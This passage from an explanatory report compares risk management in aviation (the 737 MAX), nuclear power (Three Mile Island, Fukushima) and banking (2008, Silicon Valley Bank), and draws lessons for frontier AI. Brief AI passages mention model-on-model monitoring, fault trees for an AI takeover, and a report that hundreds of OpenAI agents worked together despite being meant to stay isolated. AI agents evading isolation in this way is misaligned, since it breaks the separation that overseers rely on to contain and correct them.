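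The FAA does not require a probability calculation where nobody can produce a good one. Evacuations happen in so many ways that it has found no workable scenarios for calculating the risk from some emergency equipment, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of pilot error. It recommends safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", and it will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. Aviation therefore takes precautions against unknown risks, although it is usually the model for managing known ones.

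### Learning from accidents

Certification misses some dangers, so aviation also relies on finding them later. Crews and mechanics report faults even when nobody is hurt, so that engineers can correct them before they cause an accident. After a crash, investigators use the flight recorders and wreckage to establish the cause. Regulators can order changes or ground every aircraft of the type until its manufacturer fixes the problem. Designers of later aircraft then have to consider that kind of failure, even if nobody had foreseen it before.

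In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. The NTSB told senators that it does not write operating standards or certify aircraft. It can therefore criticise the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), without judging its own work, but it cannot make the FAA act.

The process can be slow. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule addresses, two of them from 1999. In those two, the NTSB asked for a reliable backup for the system that moves the rudder and for proof that aircraft could land safely after a flight control jammed. In a third, from 2014, it asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA published the new guidance ten years later, after unjustified assumptions had contributed to two crashes of the same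 aircraft model.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a high reading from either was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

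Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the company rated this failure "major" in normal flight. Safety rules allow a major failure to happen up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on catastrophic single failures does not apply to it. The rating therefore allowed a design in which one bad sensor could activate MCAS.

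The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would quickly recognise the movement of the stabilizer, counteract it and, if it continued, follow a standard procedure for switching off the motor. This assumption was consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause. On the accident flights, the control column shook and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

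Real crews responded in different ways. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Their captain reported several of the alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again. On that next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, the pilots did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor, but by then the nose was so far down that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The recorder data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, and MCAS activated again. Boeing had needed pilots to recover from this fault reliably, but only one of the three crews recovered.

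Boeing had an earlier warning. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test in late 2012. FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabilizer. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

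Under the FAA's current definition, the faulty sensor looks a lot like a single failure, because it both activated MCAS and set off alarms that made the problem harder for the pilots to diagnose. After the first crash, Boeing officials told American Airlines pilots that MCAS did not have a single point of failure, because the pilot was part of the system and acted as the backup. The FAA's head of aviation safety later took a similar view. This argument is hard to accept because Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed, and the alarms meant they were not an independent backup.

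The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash while Boeing worked on a redesign. Good Morning America reported on an FAA analysis that found the potential for more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if MCAS was not changed. That is an average of one every three years, for a kind of failure that should never happen in the life of the fleet under the rule. The second crash came less than five months after the first. At a steady rate of one crash every three years, the chance of another crash that soon would be about 13 percent, and lower while the fleet was still small. The FAA's estimate may have been too optimistic, though one crash cannot prove it.

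Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and it was still grounded when the House report came out 18 months later, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA would not let the plane return to service until MCAS took data from both sensors.

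Boeing's engineers had listed the failure as a hazard, so it was not a black swan for the company. But they rated its severity incorrectly, and every later safeguard depended on that rating. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulations were flawed.

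The FAA's 2024 guidance is meant to close this gap. Manufacturers should now check that crews will recognise a warning and can be expected to act on it in time, and they should consult pilots and specialists in human behaviour. But if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable, they may still assume that the crew will respond correctly.

### What frontier AI lacks

The calculation behind the one-in-a-billion figure started from an accident rate. There is no such rate for AI catastrophes, which is a problem for any company that wants to set its own risk threshold as a probability.

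Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for experience to accumulate. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Manufacturers can cite an older system's service record if the new one is similar enough, although one addition, such as MCAS, can make a familiar aircraft behave differently. AI companies replace their best models within months. A model may handle a vast number of requests in that time, but its record is weak evidence about a successor with new capabilities.

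An AI catastrophe is also difficult to divide into parts with known failure rates. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power, finance and biological laboratories, but left out techniques designed for hardware reliability. They doubt that fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of smaller ones, would be enough alone, because AI catastrophes also depend on economic, political and social factors. They still think AI companies should learn from other industries, and recommend methods such as structured expert forecasts.

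Deliberate attacks make the probability of a catastrophe even harder to calculate. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers consider under section 25.1309, but catastrophic AI risks include deliberate cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons. Engineers can multiply the probabilities of two faults if the faults are unrelated, which may not hold when an attacker is looking for a way to cause both.

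The single-failure rule applies to AI better than the one-in-a-billion target because it doesn't require estimating a probability. An AI company can assume that any one safeguard will fail and ask what else would stop the harm. It would also have to check that its safeguards are independent, which may be difficult if it uses one copy of a model to monitor another. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

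Learning from accidents as aviation does also requires that they be limited in size. The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and regulators could then ground the remaining aircraft while Boeing corrected the design. OpenAI could similarly learn from the Hugging Face breach because it could still shut the model down. Nobody could recall an engineered virus that was already spreading, or a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded.

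## How does nuclear power plan for accidents it did not foresee?

When American utilities ordered their first large reactors in the 1960s, no plant of that kind had had a severe accident, so engineers could not start from an accident rate as Concorde's regulators did. Instead, they chose a list of accidents and designed plants to survive them. In the 1970s they also began calculating the odds of accidents not on the list. Since the 2011 Fukushima disaster, American plants have had to prepare for losing power and cooling, whatever the cause.

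Most of this planning concerns cooling, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The heat is about 6 or 7 percent of full power at first and falls to around half a percent after a day. In a large reactor, that can boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day. If the cooling pumps stop for too long, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage.

### The design basis and defence in depth

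The design basis is the set of accidents that engineers build a plant to withstand. In the standard example, the largest cooling pipe breaks completely, and the emergency pumps have to keep the fuel covered with water even if one part of the emergency system also fails. For natural hazards, US rules require designers to start from the worst earthquakes and floods on record in the area, then add a safety margin because the records are short and imprecise.

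A beyond-design-basis event is one more severe than a nuclear plant was designed to withstand. People may still have foreseen it. A plant's owner may know that a larger flood is possible and decide, with the regulator's agreement, that it is too unlikely to build for.

The owner also has a financial interest in that decision, since assuming a bigger earthquake makes the plant more expensive. Jiji Press' *Court Finds Hamaoka Reactor Restart Unlikely after Scandal* describes how Chubu Electric wanted to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a Japanese coast that could suffer a very large earthquake. In January 2026 it emerged that the company had cherry-picked data on how strongly the ground might shake. Chubu withdrew its applications in September.

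Defence in depth is the practice of adding further layers of protection in case the earlier ones fail. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels in 1996:

1. Build the plant well enough that faults are rare.
2. Detect faults and correct them before they become accidents.
3. Use emergency systems to control the accidents in the design basis.
4. If an accident goes beyond the design basis, limit the damage to the fuel and keep the radioactive material inside the plant.
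5. If radioactive material escapes, protect people nearby, for instance by evacuating them.

The fourth and fifth levels exist because the designers may have been wrong about the first three. As with an aircraft's backup systems, the levels help much less if a single cause can make several of them fail.

### Event trees and fault trees

The design basis specifies which accidents a plant should survive, but not how likely the others are. Engineers try to estimate those likelihoods with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into chains of events and combines the events' estimated probabilities.

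An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to its possible causes. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 20 years. It then relies on two diesel generators, and if both fail, on a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. (The numbers here are invented.)

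The fault tree for the generators has two branches:

- Each generator fails separately, with a 2 percent chance for each: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.
- One cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both: 0.0006.

Either branch alone would leave the plant without generators, so the engineer adds the two probabilities and gets 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. The engineer then enters that figure in the event tree. The steam-driven pump fails one time in ten, and we assume for simplicity that the grid always returns before a working pump gives out.

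| Grid lost (0.05 a year) and then... | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.999 | about 0.05 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both generators fail, pump works | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.000045 | Fuel stays cool |
| Both generators fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

The last row comes to one core-damage accident in 200,000 years. A full assessment repeats this calculation for many other starting events, such as broken pipes and fires, and adds up the frequencies of all the chains that end in core damage. The total is the plant's core-damage frequency.

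The result depends on what the engineer includes. If she forgot that one cause could disable both generators, her estimate would fall to one accident in 500,000 years. A larger mistake would be to leave out a flood that disables the grid connection, both generators and the pump's controls all at once. If such a flood came once in 1,000 years, it alone would cause core damage 200 times as often as she calculated.

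Researchers have also drawn both kinds of tree for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, as Koessler and Schuett note, even though the failure rates are unknown.

### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the first full assessment of this kind. His team's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) examined two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Its executive summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

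Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of the largest pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances, combined with equipment failures and human error, contributed more to the risk of a core melt. The trees showed a weakness in the design basis. This finding was more useful than the overall figure and did not depend on that figure being accurate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. In 1978 the group supported the study's method and recommended using it more widely. But it could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, and it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticised the limited data and the treatment of failures with a common cause, and said the executive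 summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later, on 28 March, the main feedwater pumps stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. A control-room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, while water kept escaping through the valve. About half the core melted, though the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material.

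The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak made worse by human error, the type of accident that the *Reactor Safety Study* had singled out. The study had not predicted this sequence of events, and its models were better at representing operators who forgot a step than operators who misread the situation and switched off a working system. The accident also gave some support to Lewis's doubts about the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, though a single event could have been bad luck. American power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2.5 percent chance of a core melt in that time.

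Much of the same chain of events had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged his company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. President Carter's commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described the episode in its 1979 report. Like Boeing with its 2012 simulator test, the company had evidence that people would not respond as the design assumed.

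### The one-in-10,000 benchmark

After Three Mile Island, the NRC returned to probabilistic risk assessment and had to decide how much risk was acceptable. In its 1986 safety goals, it stated that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of people nearby, and that the plant's risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity.

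The NRC then put numbers on the first goal. For an average person living close to a plant, the chance of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the chance of dying in all other accidents combined. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of accidental death, so the limit came to about 5 in 10 million. The NRC applied the same 0.1 percent limit to deaths from cancer.

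Calculating deaths requires assumptions about wind, evacuation and the health effects of radiation, so the NRC also adopted a simpler benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage can occur without harming anyone outside the plant, as happened at Three Mile Island. The benchmark for a large and early release of radioactive material is ten times stricter, at one per 100,000 reactor-years.

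The world has a little over 400 power reactors. Even if each one exactly met the American benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be an average of 0.04 core-damage events a year, or one every 25 years. The chance of at least one event in any 25-year period would be about 63 percent.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total. At the benchmark rate, two of them should have suffered core damage.

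| | Number | Average rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected at the benchmark | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Severe accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |

Three accidents are too few to show that the industry missed the benchmark. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 32 percent chance of three or more accidents. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. The count is also open to argument, since it leaves out partial meltdowns at some early power stations, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, but includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that the NRC never licensed. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the old rate may not apply to today's reactors.

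The record is more useful for ruling out very optimistic claims. If the average had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would have been about 0.1 percent.

The five damaged reactors are not five independent pieces of evidence either, because one tsunami wrecked three of them.

### Was the Fukushima tsunami foreseeable?

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. Its three running reactors shut down and its diesel generators started, as the designers had intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 or 15 metres high flooded the site, which was 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the generators, some of the batteries, and the switchgear that distributed the generators' power. Three cores melted over the next few days.

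The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), called the tsunami *sōteigai*, meaning outside what anyone had assumed. It did exceed the design basis, which allowed for a wave of about 6 metres. But in 2008 TEPCO's own staff had calculated that a great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima could send water up to 15.7 metres at the plant. They relied on a 2002 report in which the government's earthquake researchers warned that such an earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. TEPCO's managers doubted that assumption and asked a civil engineering society to study it. They gave the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

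In July 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission blamed TEPCO, the regulators and the government, and said the regulators were too close to the company they supervised. That October, TEPCO admitted that it could have taken more precautions.

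Courts have been less willing to say that individuals should have foreseen the Fukushima accident. In 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion in a case brought by shareholders. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because it found that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami. In March 2025, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges.

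In June 2022, the Supreme Court rejected residents' claims against the government on different grounds, as 滝口 (2023) explains in the Asahi Shimbun report *原発事故、国の責任認めず 仙台高裁判決 最高裁判決に沿った判断に*. The judges held that the actual earthquake and tsunami were far larger than predicted, so the accident would have happened even if the government had made TEPCO build a seawall. They did not clearly decide whether the government could have foreseen the danger. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, arguing that the government could have foreseen it and that waterproofing the buildings would have helped.

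Lower courts have followed the majority. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court found a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened even if the government had used its powers. The court also held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence, because Japan's nuclear compensation law does not require proof of fault, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*. On 28 October the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay ¥63 million to 212 residents and again rejected the claims against the state, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *일본 법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마 원전 피해 주민 212명에 5억 원 배상"* (2026).

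These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because they addressed different questions. The criminal courts asked whether the warning was strong enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down, while Kurokawa's commission examined the whole system's failure to prepare. A warning too weak to justify closing a power station can still justify moving a generator uphill. The tsunami was a known risk by the definition used here, because TEPCO's staff had described the event and roughly how high the water might reach, although they did not know its probability and had assumed a smaller earthquake.

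The Supreme Court's reasoning about the seawall also shows the weakness of protecting a plant against one predicted wave. A wall built for the 2008 estimate might have been too low or in the wrong place. Other precautions depended less on the forecast. For example, one air-cooled generator at Fukushima stood on higher ground, where it and its switchgear stayed dry. It kept working, and the operators used it to cool two reactors, neither of which melted.

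### Portable pumps and generators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew a similar lesson. In March 2012 it ordered US plants to prepare for events beyond their design basis, and *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned those orders into a general rule, section 50.155 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The current text of *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the eCFR requires planners to start by assuming that a natural event has cut off all of the plant's alternating-current power and its normal access to the river, sea or other place where it sends its waste heat. They must show how the crew would restore or maintain core cooling, the containment building, and cooling of the pools that hold used fuel, but they do not have to estimate how likely such an event is. The plan has to work at every reactor on the site at once, which Fukushima's plan did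 not do.

The usual plan has three stages. The crew first relies on whatever still works, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. It then connects portable pumps and generators stored at the plant. For longer emergencies, the industry keeps more equipment at centres in Memphis and Phoenix and aims to deliver it to any American plant within 24 hours. The plan is required to include outside help because it has to keep cooling going indefinitely.

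A separate part of the rule covers explosions or fires that destroy large areas of a plant, a concern since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Plants need trained staff and plans for fighting the fire, limiting damage to the fuel and reducing any release of radiation. They also have to monitor the water level in the fuel pools remotely, because workers may be unable to get near the pools.

But the rule only requires plants to protect the portable equipment against natural events up to the size assumed in the original design basis. At a plant designed for a 6-metre flood, a 15-metre flood could knock out the permanent generators and wash away the portable ones too.

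The NRC staff had proposed a stricter rule. After Fukushima, the agency made operators recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods, and the draft rule would have required them to prepare for the recalculated hazards. NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that the commissioners removed this requirement and one for drills, although the NRC's guidance still covers drills. They approved the final version by three votes to two in January 2019, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*.

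Jeff Baran, one of the two commissioners who dissented, objected that plants would be preparing for hazards using outdated calculations from decades earlier. The majority preferred to deal with the new figures plant by plant. Baran's objection seems right for the equipment stored on site, because that equipment is meant to survive an event larger than the designers expected. The equipment in Memphis and Phoenix partly compensates because a flood at the plant cannot reach it, but it is useful only if the crew can keep the fuel cool until it arrives.

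### What each approach covers

The nuclear industry uses known-risk methods and preparations for surprise at the same plants, because each depends on different knowledge.

| Approach | What planners need to know | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis | The accident and its likely size | A larger event than they chose |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | The chains of failure and their rough odds | A missing chain or an unrecognised common cause |
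| Portable equipment | Which functions the plant cannot do without | An event that destroys the equipment or delays the crew |
| Evacuation | Who is at risk if radiation escapes, and where they can go | A release too fast for people to get away |

Portable equipment can help in accidents with unforeseen causes because reactor engineers know a great deal about the danger those accidents lead to. Whatever the cause, overheated fuel needs water. The approach would be much less useful against a new kind of harm, because nobody would know which function to restore.

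It also cannot reverse a meltdown. Three reactors at Fukushima hold an estimated 880 tons of melted fuel debris. By the end of April 2025, TEPCO's robotic arm had removed less than 4 grams of it, and the company has put off full-scale removal until fiscal year 2037 at the earliest. About 160,000 people were living away from their homes in 2012, and 22,625 still were in May 2026, according to SBS.

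## What did finance learn about managing extreme losses?

Banks have far more data about losses than nuclear plants do, because markets produce new prices every working day. Yet in 2007 and 2008 several of the largest banks lost much more than their models had predicted. Their usual measure of risk left out the size of the worst losses, and they had fitted many of their models to calm years.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

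Value at risk is the loss a portfolio should stay below over a given period, at a given level of confidence. If a bank calculates a 99 percent daily value at risk of $10 million, it expects to lose less than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. With about 250 trading days in a year, it expects a larger loss on two or three of them, but it can't tell from this measure how much larger.

Expected shortfall is the average loss on those worst days. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank regulators, defines it in *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) as the average of all potential losses beyond the value at risk. Two invented portfolios show how the two measures differ.

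| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% daily value at risk | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss on nine out of ten of the worst days | about $12 million | $11 million |
| Loss on the tenth | about $12 million | $1.9 billion |
| Expected shortfall | $12 million | about $200 million |

A bank that looked only at value at risk would treat the two portfolios as equally dangerous. If the bank had $500 million to cover losses, portfolio A would be very unlikely to bankrupt it, but portfolio B could do so in a day. A loss that large would occur about once in 1,000 trading days, or once every four years.

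The accuracy of an expected shortfall estimate depends on how much the analyst knows about the worst day. An analyst whose records contained no $1.9 billion day would put portfolio B's expected shortfall at $11 million and conclude that it was safer than portfolio A. An insurer has the same problem when it has not yet seen the largest loss from a fat-tailed hazard.

### "25-standard deviation" losses

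In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, explained a 27 percent loss in one of the bank's hedge funds since the start of the year by saying the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far results usually stray from their average. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss at least two standard deviations worse than average would happen on about one trading day in 44, and a loss at least five standard deviations worse would happen about once in 14,000 years.

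Some commentators took Viniar to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated that if losses followed a bell curve, it would happen about once in 10¹³⁵ years, while the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. They suggested investors ask whether the people managing their money were incredibly unlucky or just incompetent.

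Taleb gives a more formal version of this argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, had called its losses a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. The chance of such a loss is about 1 in 10²³ on a bell curve, but 1 in 203 on one fat-tailed curve of the same scale. Suppose someone initially gives the fat-tailed curve only a one-in-10-billion chance of being right, and the bell curve the rest. After seeing the loss, they should consider the fat-tailed curve about 65 billion times more likely than the bell curve, which makes the loss evidence that the model was wrong.

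The probability of a loss as large as the one Viniar described depends on how fat the tail is. Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails as an excuse because they find that the probability would still be negligible if the decimal point moved a hundred places. On the curve Taleb uses, however, such a loss would come about once in 1,250 trading days, or five years.

A risk estimate depends as much on the years of data chosen as on the curve. Suppose a fund's daily standard deviation is 0.5 percent in calm years and 2.5 percent in a crisis. A 5 percent loss in one day is then ten standard deviations by the calm-year figure and two by the crisis figure. Andrew Lo and Mark Mueller's *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) describes a real case from August 2007, when a common stock-trading strategy lost about 25 percent in three days. Judged by the strategy's movements in 2006,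 that was a seven-standard-deviation loss, with a probability of about 1 in 770 billion.

Lo and Mueller doubt that a longer history would have helped much, because markets change. Mortgage models had the same problem. US house prices had not fallen nationwide since the 1930s, and lenders were making riskier loans than those in the older records.

Goldman was surprised again in 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the value of the franc. Kay reports that Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, called Goldman's experience a "20-plus standard deviation" event.

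### Was the 2008 crisis foreseeable?

Congress appointed a commission to explain the financial crisis. In the *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, published in January 2011, the majority called the crisis avoidable and rejected the view of many bankers and officials that nobody could have foreseen it. They cited a surge in risky mortgages, unsustainable house prices, reports of predatory lending and fast-growing household debt as warning signs. They also thought the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could have restrained the lending by setting mortgage standards. The commission warned that the crisis would happen again if people accepted "the refrain that no one could have seen this coming".

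CNN Money's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reported that four of the ten commissioners dissented. They dissented mainly over what had caused the crisis.

The majority's account gives the other side some support. Senior officials had debated whether there was a housing bubble but did not realise that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. When two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns failed in June 2007, officials thought the funds were unusual, although many others held similar investments. They also believed that banks had spread the risk of bad mortgages widely, when it was concentrated. A commission that knows how a crisis ended can also pick out the important warnings much more easily than an official who receives them among many others.

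So people could describe the danger in the housing market, but few could describe how it would spread, and banks could have protected themselves without knowing that. At the end of 2007 Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of capital (its owners' money) and $383.6 billion of liabilities. If its assets had lost about 3 percent of their value, for any reason, its capital would have been wiped out. The commission is right that this weakness was visible and that regulators had the power to correct it.

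### What regulators changed

The Basel Committee (2016) replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules for trading losses, so that banks would have to account for the size of their worst losses. Banks must also calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe market stress, so that data from calm years doesn't lead them to underestimate it. The old rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, but in 2008 some markets had almost no buyers. The new rules assume longer periods for investments that are harder to sell.

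The committee did not exempt risks that banks could not model. If a bank has too little price data to model a risk, it faces a separate and stricter capital requirement, based on losses in a stress scenario. A trading desk whose model performs badly has to use a standard formula set by regulators instead. The committee estimated in 2019 that its revised rules would raise the capital required for trading by 22 percent on average. BIS's *Revised market risk framework* describes the trading positions of banks before the crisis as "materially undercapitalised". (BIS is the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.)

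Supervisory stress tests address a different error, relying on each bank's own view of what could go wrong. The regulator writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates whether each large bank would still have enough capital. Nobody has to estimate how likely the scenario is. But if the regulator chooses the wrong scenario, a bank can pass the test and still be in danger.

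A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. Britain's financial regulator began requiring these tests in 2010. They make managers examine combinations of events they would otherwise dismiss as too unlikely. Koessler and Schuett recommend a similar exercise for AI companies, called the fishbone method, in which a team starts from a catastrophe and repeatedly asks how it might occur.

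Capital buffers give banks more protection against losses than banks such as Bear Stearns had. A buffer is capital that a bank holds above the legal minimum. The bank can use it up in a crisis, but then has to limit dividends and bonuses. In the United States, regulators set part of the buffer based on the bank's losses in the stress test. Capital is useful because it absorbs losses whether or not anyone predicted their cause.

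Resolution plans are for when all this fails. A large bank has to explain in advance how the authorities could close it without bringing down others. The authorities had no such plans in 2008, when they arranged a rescue of Bear Stearns, let Lehman Brothers fail and then rescued the insurer AIG. A month before Lehman collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still seeking information about the firm's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

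### Silicon Valley Bank

These reforms did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement by the bank". The danger was rising interest rates, one of the most familiar risks in banking.

SVB's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, older bonds lose value. A ten-year bond paying 1.5 percent a year, for example, loses about a fifth of its price if new bonds pay 4 percent. A bank can avoid the loss by waiting for its bonds to mature, but only if its depositors don't ask for their money first. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94 percent of SVB's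 deposits exceeded the government's insurance limit, so the holders of nearly all that money had a reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

SVB's own measurements showed the problem. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review, the bank had repeatedly broken its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 managers changed the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which put the bank back within its limit without reducing the risk. They also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. Managers arranged more funding, but too slowly, and made the tests' assumptions less cautious.

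Supervisors were slow as well. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had, but the Fed had rated its management satisfactory until 2021. Staff spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required improvements, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In mid-February 2023, a briefing to the Fed's board named SVB as an example of a large bank with serious safety problems.

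On 8 March SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of its deposits. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

SVB was not due to take its first supervisory stress test until 2024, and an earlier test might not have found the problem. The Virginia Bankers Association doubts that a test built on broad economic scenarios would have caught SVB's particular risks. Bankers have an interest in fewer tests, but the Fed's main scenario for 2022 supports the point because it kept short-term interest rates near zero. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another part of its review, adds that an internal report on the main risks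 in 2021 focused more on low rates. A reverse stress test would have had a better chance of finding the problem. Managers would have started by assuming that SVB could not repay its depositors, then worked out how that could happen. The obvious way was for depositors to withdraw their money while SVB's bonds were worth less than it had paid for them.

A second review, which the Fed commissioned from the consultancy Starling, went further and found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed (NBC Palm Springs, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*, 2026). Some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right. That attitude is especially harmful with rare disasters, because certainty often comes too late to act on.

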